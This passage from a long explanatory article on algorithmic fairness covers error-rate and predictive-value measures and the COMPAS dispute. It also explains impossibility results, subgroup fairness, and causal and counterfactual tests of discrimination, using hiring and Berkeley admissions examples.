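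A related measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King take fairness to require equal care for each group, and treat a difference in this ratio between groups as initial evidence of unfairness. The hiring tool makes 75 false positives and 100 false negatives in group A, a ratio of 0.75. In group B it makes 100 and 50, a ratio of 2. The tool therefore fails this test even though its error rates are the same for both groups, because group B has more unsuitable people.

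### Sufficiency: predictions that mean the same thing

Sufficiency turns the comparison round. It takes people with the same prediction and asks whether their labels depend on group:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = *ŷ*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = *ŷ*, *A* = *b*), for *ŷ* = 1 and for *ŷ* = 0.

The most common version, predictive parity, checks only positive predictions. The share of these that prove correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), or true positives / (true positives + false positives). The hiring tool fails because its PPV is 80% in group A (300 out of 375) and 60% in group B (150 out of 250). It also fails on rejections, since 16% of the people it rejects from group A are suitable, compared with under 7% in group B.

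Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. In each group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% should have the predicted outcome. Predictive parity can still fail when the scores are calibrated. Suppose everyone on a shortlist has a score of either 90% or 60%, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. If half of the shortlisted people in group A have the higher score, but only a quarter of those in group B do, then 75% of those in group A and 67.5% of those in group B would be suitable.

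Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical argument for calibration. If a score of 70% means a 70% chance of the predicted outcome in one group and 50% in another, people using the score have an incentive to treat the same score differently depending on the group. An employer who learns that a hiring tool's recommendations are right 80% of the time for group A and 60% for group B might discount those for group B. Grazioso and colleagues describe sufficiency as the decision-maker's perspective, and independence and separation as that of the person being judged. Calibration also has a long history outside machine learning. Chouldechova reports that specialists in educational and psychological testing consider a test with this property free of predictive bias.

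The table gives the hiring tool's results on all of these measures and on overall accuracy. Grazioso and colleagues treat overall accuracy as a separate and less informative test because it combines different kinds of mistake.

| Family | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Selection rate | 37.5% | 25% |
| Separation | False positive rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Separation | False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
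| Sufficiency | Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |
| Sufficiency | Share of rejections that are correct | 84% | 93.3% |
| Other | Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 85% |
| Other | False positives per false negative | 0.75 | 2 |

### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between error rates and predictive values became a public controversy in May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the COMPAS risk score in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. The reporters took people scored in 2013 and 2014, counted anyone above 4 as higher-risk, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the predictions were right about equally often for black and white defendants but were wrong in different ways.

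| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher-risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Labelled higher-risk, among those not arrested again (FPR) | about 45% | about 23% |
| Labelled lower-risk, among those arrested again (FNR) | about 28% | about 48% |
| Arrested again, among all (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Researchers at Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, relied on the first row and replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. They also observed that error rates are hard to equalise in practice when groups reoffend at very different rates. Flores and colleagues, a separate group of academics, defended the score as calibrated.

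Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or more. Its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics thought more suitable. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among people who were not arrested again, a black defendant's odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times a white defendant's. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

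She also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. Suppose the guidelines allow between one and three years, and a judge gives the maximum to everyone labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the maximum sentence minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, this is 2 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 0.44 years, or just over five months.

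*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had mistakenly kept some reoffenders in their dataset, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values but barely changed the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more basic problem is that everyone in the dispute used arrests to measure reoffending, so uneven policing could have distorted both sides' figures.

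### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova explained the dispute with an identity that follows from the definitions alone. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. The group has *p* × *n* suitable people, and the tool shortlists a share 1 − FNR of them. It also has (1 − *p*) × *n* unsuitable people, and the tool shortlists a share FPR of those. So

true positives = (1 − FNR) × *p* × *n*,

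false positives = FPR × (1 − *p*) × *n*.

A shortlist with a given PPV contains (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. With a PPV of 80%, for instance, there is one false positive for every four true ones. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives

FPR × (1 − *p*) / ((1 − FNR) × *p*) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

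For group A, the hiring tool's figures give 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.75 = 0.125. For group B, they give 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, which is also 0.125. The error rates match only because group B's lower predictive value offsets its lower base rate.

Suppose the employer requires a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 25% in both groups. The last two factors are then identical, so the false positive rates must differ in proportion to *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 0.67 for group A and 0.25 for group B. This gives false positive rates of 12.5% for group A and 4.7% for group B. Retraining cannot close this gap, because the two rates can be equal only if both are zero, which means that the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person.

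The same arithmetic explains much of what ProPublica found. With base rates of 51% and 39%, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If COMPAS had had equal predictive values and false negative rates for both groups, black defendants who did not reoffend would still have been about 1.6 times as likely to get a high-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. The actual figure was about 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

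Chouldechova lists three ways out, each of which gives up one of the equalities:

1. Equalise the PPV and the false positive rate, and let the false negative rates differ.
2. Equalise the PPV and the false negative rate, and let the false positive rates differ.
3. Equalise both error rates, and let the PPVs differ.

The first can leave one group with a very high false negative rate. If the hiring tool kept a PPV of 80% in both groups and still found 75% of suitable people in group B, equal false positive rates would mean finding only 28% of suitable people in group A. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that the tool would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders. The hiring tool is an example of the third option. COMPAS fits none of the three, because its PPVs were roughly equal but both of its error rates differed between the groups. Chouldechova suggests that the third may be preferable,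 at least in some cases, because the other two tend to reduce the disparity among people with one label and increase it among people with the other.

### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in either group with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals the score.
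- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who lack the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions adapt equal error rates to scores. Under the theorem, all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

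The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the sum of the scores in a group equals the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the group's average score is its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, or equivalently (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*).

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *y* is below 1, dividing gives *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and the base rates are equal. Otherwise, *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so everyone with the outcome gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%.

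The theorem covers a case that the simpler argument from predictive parity misses. A hiring tool might shortlist 300 suitable people from group A, 150 from group B and no unsuitable people. It would have equal error rates and a PPV of 100% in both groups, even though it rejected 150 suitable people. But 14% of the people it rejected from group A would be suitable, compared with 6% from group B, so the tool would not satisfy sufficiency in full.

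Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When base rates are equal, the simplest way to satisfy all three is to give everyone the same score, which does not help a judge distinguish between people. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a human judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

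### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures for similar reasons. The hiring tool's gap in selection rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates, and the same is true of any tool with equal error rates. If TPR is the true positive rate, 1 − FNR, then

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

Bargh and colleagues use this relation to show that equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool is as likely to choose an unsuitable person as a suitable one, as it would be if it chose at random.

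Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. In its test data, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repaid on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers. A model that preselects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups, preselects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. The bank could instead preselect 30% of each group while still including 70% of those who would repay. But it would then preselect 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and about 26% of the young workers who would not.

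Bargh and colleagues warn that the Dutch human rights institute's framework recommends demographic parity without mentioning error rates. An audit based on selection rates alone may miss unequal error rates, or may find unequal selection rates in a tool whose error rates are equal, as in the hiring example. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to investigate base rates before drawing a conclusion. That is difficult when people use demographic parity because they have no labels, though even a rough estimate of base rates might help.

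When base rates differ, then, the three families fit together as follows for yes-or-no decisions:

| Combination | When it is possible |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only if the tool selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate |
| Independence and sufficiency | Never |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only if prediction is perfect |

The middle row follows because equal selection rates, combined with predictions that mean the same thing in both groups, would imply equal base rates.

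### Groups defined by several traits

A tool can pass these two-group tests for sex and for race separately and still fail them for a particular combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Their example is a classifier that accepts only black men and white women from a population divided evenly by race and sex.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
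| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who looked only at the totals would find perfect parity, although the tool rejects every black woman and every white man. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in real tools. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up study in which Kearns and his co-authors found that common methods for making models fair often equalised rates for single traits but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

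The obvious remedy is to test every subgroup, but no imperfect tool could pass. The people it misclassified are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore test only subgroups that someone can define by a rule of a chosen type from protected traits, such as "women over 50 with a disability". For selection rates, they require every such subgroup *g* to satisfy

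*α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*) ≤ *γ*.

Here *α* is the subgroup's share of the population, *β* is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is the tolerance. In the example above, black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product *αβ* is 0.125. A parallel definition for false positive rates counts only people who lack the outcome.

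Multiplying by *α* keeps a tool from failing because of a chance result in a tiny subgroup, but it can also let a tool pass when it excludes an entire small minority. If a tool accepts half the population and nobody from a group that makes up 1% of it, the product is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the tool passes with a tolerance of 0.01. A specification that uses this definition needs a separate check for any small group that the law protects.

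The number of subgroups also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no traits produce more than a thousand combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is about as hard as predicting the tool's decisions from protected traits alone, which is a standard machine learning problem. If a rule predicts those decisions noticeably better than guessing, the people it picks out are a subgroup that the tool favours or disfavours. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data, so an auditor can use them to search. Kearns and colleagues pair this search with a training algorithm that corrects the model for whichever subgroup the search finds. On data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, this roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups, and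 the models still had some predictive value.

The equivalent for calibration, multicalibration, requires scores to be accurate in every subgroup of a chosen class. The restriction matters here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that a score calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, will be miscalibrated for some of the other groups its subjects belong to unless it is perfectly accurate.

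### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A bank may offer several credit tiers, and a hospital may sort patients into several levels of urgency. Grazioso and colleagues extend the measures to these decisions by applying them to every outcome and reporting the largest gap between any two groups on any outcome. Demographic parity then requires each group to have the same share of people in every tier, and equalised odds requires each kind of mistake to be equally common across groups. Placing a top-tier customer in the middle tier is a different kind of mistake from placing that customer in the lowest.

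Auditors often simplify by merging the outcomes into two, such as "dropped out" and "everything else". Grazioso and colleagues tested this on a dataset that records whether students dropped out, were still enrolled or graduated, grouping the students by gender and by whether they came from abroad. With all three outcomes, the largest gap between groups in predicted shares was 0.48. When they reduced the same predictions to "still enrolled" or not, it was 0.27. Across their experiments, merging understated gaps by up to 0.4, but it sometimes exaggerated them. For example, a gap in accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.40 when they trained a separate model on the merged outcomes.

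Some of the understatement arises because the full measure reports the outcome with the largest gap, while a merged measure may cover a different outcome. An auditor who ran the two-way comparison for each outcome and kept the largest gap would recover the full figure for selection rates. Error rates are harder to recover, because once "graduated" and "still enrolled" become one category, the auditor can't see whether the tool mistakes future graduates for dropouts more often in one group.

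One of the conflicts described above has an exception when there are three or more outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues prove that independence and separation can then both hold despite unequal base rates, even if the tool is better than random. Suppose half the students in each of two groups graduate. In the first group 30% drop out and 20% stay enrolled, while in the second these figures are reversed. A tool that recognises graduates fairly well but cannot distinguish dropouts from students who are still enrolled will predict each outcome equally often in both groups. Among students with the same actual outcome, it will also make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. It passes both tests because the groups differ only in their split between dropouts and enrolled students, which it cannot detect. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be exceedingly rare in practice unless someone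 designs for it, and such a tool would be of little use to a college that wanted to help likely dropouts.

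## Non-discrimination as the absence of causal influence

A gap in rates does not show why the rates differ. Two universities could each admit 45% of men and 30% of women, one because its staff mark women down and the other because women mostly apply to departments with few places. The first university is turning women away for being women, while the second may not be.

On the causal view, a decision discriminates when it happened because of a protected characteristic. Testing for discrimination therefore means working out what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group. Courts reason similarly. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the US Supreme Court's 2020 explanation that a "but-for" test directs judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The main difficulty is changing only one thing, because a person's sex or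 race affects so much else about their life.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The standard example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study, and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to the teaching page *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Many retellings add that someone sued the university, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found that there was no such lawsuit. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

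| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet the overall admission rate was much higher for men. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' admission rates using the same weights for both sexes. The averages were 39% for men and 43% for women.

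Controlling for department makes the admissions gap disappear, just as controlling for the professional certificate does in the hiring example. A causal analysis adds an explicit account of how sex, department and admission affect one another.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second. The simplest diagram for Berkeley has three arrows:

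- sex → department
- department → admission
- sex → admission

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) stresses that leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger assumption than including it, because an arrow allows for an influence that may be zero, while omitting it rules the influence out.

Each variable has an equation that gives its value, or its probability, from the variables whose arrows point to it. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a simplified university with an arts and a science department. Half of female applicants and 70% of male applicants choose science. Arts admits 10% of its applicants and science 80%, regardless of sex. The university therefore admits 45% of women (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 59% of men (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8), a gap of 14 percentage points. In an alternative version, applicants make the same choices, but the university ignores department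 and admits 10% of women and 24% of men, which is also a gap of 14 points.

To predict the effect of a change, the analyst performs an intervention, which means replacing one equation with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on it. Changing the sex on an application that has already reached the science department makes no difference in the first version, but raises a woman's chance from 10% to 24% in the second.

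We couldn't distinguish these two universities using data on the overall gap, however much we had. We could using admission rates by department, but only if the diagram includes every relevant factor. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who pioneered this method, has a fuller diagram of the Berkeley case that adds career objectives and aptitude (reproduced in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, 2020). The university had no record of aptitude, so the table can't rule out that the few women who applied to department A were much stronger than the men, in which case an even-handed department might have admitted 90% of them instead of 82%.

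### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known causal test for a prediction comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

*P*(*Ŷ*_{*A*←*a*}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*_{*A*←*a*′}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

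for every prediction *y* and every other group *a*′. Here *a* is the person's actual group, *x* is the rest of their record, and *U* stands for background factors that nothing in the record causes. The subscript *A* ← *a*′ means that the analyst sets the group to *a*′ and lets everything that depends on it change too.

Recall Anna, the accountant with a test score of 78, seven years' experience after a three-year break for childcare, and a 45% chance of an interview. Suppose the causal model says that she would have worked through those three years as a man, and that sex does not affect test scores. The calculation has three steps:

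1. Infer the background factors from Anna's record. Under this model, she would have ten years' experience without the break.
2. Set her sex to male.
3. Recalculate her record and run the tool on it. The new record has a score of 78 and ten years' experience.

If the tool gives the new record a 68% chance, it fails the test, even if it never receives anyone's sex. This test compares Anna with a version of herself whose record may differ from her own, whereas individual fairness compares her with Ben, a real applicant.

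Kusner and colleagues prove that a tool passes if it uses only factors that the protected characteristic does not influence, directly or through other variables. Recovering those factors can require knowing the characteristic. In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at car colour will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a formula that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to aggression, so in this example adding race makes an unfair formula fair.

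Kusner and colleagues also have an answer to the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values. Group membership may influence the label, perhaps because some borrowers default after prejudiced employers deny them work. In that case, Kusner and colleagues would predict only the part of the label that group membership does not cause. That part has the same base rate in every group, so the conflict doesn't arise. The conflict remains for actual defaults, and a lender who followed this advice would have to accept some losses that a more accurate model could avoid.

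Removing that difference brings the test close to demographic parity. If nothing influences both group membership and the rest of the record, counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates, because moving everyone into the other group would leave the results unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two are much the same, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Equal selection rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. For example, if an employer equalises the rates by choosing at random in one group and on merit in the other, a strong applicant's chances still depend on her group.

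A more practical problem is that nobody can observe Anna as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the tester must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, such as whether the male Anna would have had children or trained as an accountant. Data can't fully settle such questions. Records might show that women in her profession have three years' less experience on average, but the average would be the same whether every woman lost three years or half lost six and the rest none. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observed data are almost never enough to recover counterfactual probabilities without further assumptions. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the problem gets worse as measures become finer, so effects are harder to establish for individuals than for groups.

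### Separating the routes from sex to decision

Counterfactual fairness counts every route by which a protected characteristic affects a decision. Admissions at Berkeley would fail the test even if no department considered sex, because some women, had they been men, would have applied to department A and had a better chance there. Someone who thinks departments may take applicants' choices as given needs a path-specific test, which counts only some of the routes. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes how such tests sort routes into fair, unfair and spurious.

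One common measure is the natural direct effect:

*P*(*Y*_{male, *D*(female)} = 1) − *P*(*Y*_{female} = 1).

*Y* = 1 means admission, and *D*(female) is the department the applicant would choose as a woman. The formula changes her sex for the admission decision but keeps that department. The natural indirect effect instead changes the department to the one she would choose as a man, while the university still treats her as a woman.

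If the three-arrow diagram is correct, the published figures are enough to calculate both effects. In the table below, the top-left (women) and bottom-right (men) cells show the actual results, and the other two cells are hypothetical.

| | Admitted at women's rates | Admitted at men's rates |
|---|---|---|
| With women's choice of departments | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| With men's choice of departments | 51.5% | 44.5% |

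The direct effect of being treated as a man is zero if we hold department choices fixed at women's, but a seven-point drop in the chance of admission if we hold them fixed at men's. The two figures differ mainly because department A favoured women by 20 points but received few applications from them. The indirect effect, through department choice, adds 14 or 21 points to men's chances, depending on whose admission rates we use. Neither figure for the direct effect shows a disadvantage for women overall, but a specification that sets a numerical tolerance would have to state whose choices stay fixed.

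Plečko and Bareinboim add a third kind of effect, which they call spurious. It arises when the protected characteristic is associated with something it does not cause but that influences the decision. In their analysis of the COMPAS data from Florida, non-white defendants were nine points more likely to get a high-risk label. Part of that gap could come directly from race and part could run through criminal records and charges. Another part could arise because the groups differ in age. They match the three effects to the two main categories of American discrimination law, which roughly correspond to direct and indirect discrimination in the EU:

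| Effect | Example | Proposed legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Staff mark women down | Disparate treatment |
| Indirect | Women apply to departments with fewer places | Disparate impact, unless a business necessity justifies it |
| Spurious | One racial group is younger, and the tool rates young people as riskier | Disparate impact, unless a business necessity justifies it |

This match is a proposal, and others classify the effects differently. The 2020 survey, for instance, places direct, indirect and path-specific effects together under disparate treatment. Still, separating the effects reveals things that a single rate hides. The simplified university could close its gap by adding 14 percentage points to every woman's chance of admission. Selection rates would then be equal, but only because a direct effect in favour of women cancelled out an indirect effect against them.

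Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use business necessity to connect two of the conflicting group measures. If no causal route from group to outcome counts as necessary, the predictions should have equal selection rates across groups (statistical parity). If every route does, the predictions may reflect all existing differences and need only mean the same thing in each group (predictive parity). Most real cases lie in between. The two measures still conflict, but the question becomes which routes to allow.

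For Berkeley, that question is whether choice of department is a legitimate route from sex to admission. A defender of the university can say that applicants decided where to apply and that each department judged them fairly against their competitors. A critic can reply that Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the different choices at their simplified university to social pressure, and that a university has some control over how many places each department offers. Both can accept the same diagram and the same numbers, because the arrow from sex to department shows only that sex influences where people apply, not whether the university may let that influence affect admissions.

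### Whether sex and race can be causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the diagrams misrepresent what sex and race are. They dispute modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow without changing how the rest of the diagram works. The analyst needs this assumption to separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through department. Modularity requires sex to be a trait that exists on its own and then causes other things, such as an interest in mathematics.

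Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if the whole religion dropped Mass and the papacy, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive, not causal. A diagram could still show these practices and beliefs as effects of Catholicism, and an analyst might then ask what effect Catholicism has on some outcome apart from them, but this would treat parts of Catholicism as separate from it. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are also constitutive. For example, part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that people think of mathematics as male.

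They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind, but few people would call this discrimination in the sense that applies to sex. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, the same rejection would become discriminatory. On this argument, the "indirect effects" make the direct effect objectionable, so a test that removes them to isolate the effect of sex also removes the reason for testing. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier criticised attempts to measure the "treatment effect of race" in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*.

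The objection is stronger against some counterfactuals than others. Asking how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to mathematics means imagining a society with different ideas about sex, and the answer may tell us little about ours. It is less clear why the objection should rule out asking whether a particular clerk would have accepted an application with a different name at the top. The earlobe example explains why sex discrimination is especially wrong, but that does not mean a test for it has to capture everything that makes it wrong.

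### Changing the signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, bases a reply on this kind of test. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictional CVs with randomly assigned names that people tend to perceive as black or white, and the names affected how often employers called back. The experimenters changed a signal of race rather than race itself, and the result is informative because the signal normally tracks race. They checked that it did with birth records and a survey, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but were not perceived that way by respondents.

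Weinberger argues that this works even if race is a social construct. He uses Kohler-Hausmann's own example of a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Lending a commoner a cape and stick will show whether people on the pavement treat the two groups differently, though it won't explain why Royals have privileges. The same reasoning applies to studies in which nobody alters a signal, such as one that compared the race of drivers whom police stopped by day and by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark.

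Weinberger admits the method has limits. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. Audiences read a man's smile differently from a woman's, so a fair test of whether Clinton's sex had hurt her might also have to change the smiling. Once every gesture needs adjusting, there is no longer a definite signal to change. Job interviews raise the same difficulty, and Weinberger says his method cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

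An employer can use the method to test whether a name or pronoun on a CV changes a screening tool's score. Anna's career break is harder to test because it signals her sex, but the employer might also regard it as a gap in her experience. As in the Berkeley case, whether the tester should remove it depends on whether the employer is allowed to count the gap. Weinberger accepts that choosing which signals to vary involves a normative assumption. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* makes a similar point from the critics' side. It argues that all empirical tests of discrimination rely on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, which researchers rarely state, though it does not call such tests impossible.

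The two sides are therefore closer on tests of signals than their language suggests. But the reply is a much weaker defense of counterfactual fairness. Weinberger observes that someone asking whether a rejected candidate faced discrimination is presumably not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. Kusner and colleagues' definition comes close to requiring that comparison, since it lets the whole record change along with the group.

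### Estimates that depend on the diagram

Recent papers disagree about what should stay fixed when a person's demographic information is changed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "Unfairness Score", the share of people whose prediction would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed the same. A tool that never receives sex as an input would score a perfect zero for sex, however it treated career breaks. The survey adds that such measures cannot be applied directly when demographic data are incomplete, as they often are. By contrast, *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), which develops a formal logic for checking counterfactual fairness, holds that changing a loan applicant's gender also changes other features. According to the paper, if only the gender field changed, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable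 from individual fairness.

Letting other features change makes the result depend on the assumed diagram. If the diagram has an arrow from sex to years of experience, Anna's chance would be 68% instead of 45%, so the tool fails. Without that arrow, her experience stays at seven years and her chance at 45%, so the same tool passes. The statisticians' blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) points out that path-specific methods assume the diagram is known, and its title calls the underlying task a "ridiculously hard social science problem".

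In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério et al. (2026) try to measure this dependence. Algorithms can infer some arrows from data, but several diagrams often fit equally well. Valério et al. repeatedly resample the data, infer the diagrams compatible with expert knowledge, and calculate counterfactual fairness under each, which gives a confidence interval instead of a single figure. They apply the method to Adult, a standard dataset on income, and compare how much the scores vary with different amounts of expert knowledge.

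Their method assumes that the data include every relevant variable, so it could not detect a problem like the missing aptitude scores at Berkeley. An earlier method that Valério et al. discuss has the opposite limitation, since it allows for hidden influences but treats the diagram as fixed. An auditor who was unsure about both hidden influences and the diagram could get a narrow interval from either method and still be wrong about whether the tool discriminates.

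## Non-bias as agreement with a correct standard

Some people define non-bias as agreement with a correct standard. On their view, a system is unbiased when it measures what it is supposed to measure, and does so equally well for everyone. Selection rates may differ between groups if the groups differ in the thing being measured. Tests of error rates and predictive values compare a tool's predictions with a label and assume the label is correct, but people who hold this view start by questioning the label.

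The view is attractive because it requires only accuracy. An employer who wants the best staff and an applicant who wants a fair hearing can both accept it without agreeing on how to divide jobs between groups, but they must agree on what the tool measures. The essay *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, in the online magazine The Gradient, uses the SAT, an American university admissions test, as an example. A score is an unbiased measure of how good someone is at taking the SAT, and can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as future performance at college.

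Working equally well for everyone is a separate requirement, and a system can fail it even when nobody disputes the standard. A 2026 study by Luca Badolato and colleagues, summarised in National Affairs' *Healthy uncertainty*, used 12 models and more than 150 predictors to estimate how long individual Americans would live. Dates of death are about as reliable as labels can be, yet the predictions were less accurate for some groups, including men.

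### Three senses of "bias"

For a statistician, the bias of an estimate is its average error:

bias = *E*[estimate] − true value,

where *E* is the average over many repetitions. The bathroom scale that reads heavy therefore has a bias of two kilograms.

Grazioso and colleagues use a different sense of bias, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 1996. They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly disadvantages certain individuals or groups in favour of others. ISO/IEC defines bias more broadly as any systematic difference in treatment, whether or not it is unfair, including differences in how a system perceives or represents people.

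| Example | Statistical bias | Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense | ISO/IEC's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scale reads two kilograms heavy for everyone | Yes | No | No |
| A hiring tool correctly favours qualified applicants | No | No | Yes |
| A lending tool correctly predicts more defaults in a group that employers refuse to hire | No | Yes, if the resulting disadvantage is unfair | Yes |

ISO/IEC warn that reducing one kind of bias can increase another. A lender that raised the excluded group's scores might reduce an unfair disadvantage, but the scores would then understate the risk of default. A contract that only requires the lender to minimise bias is therefore contradictory.

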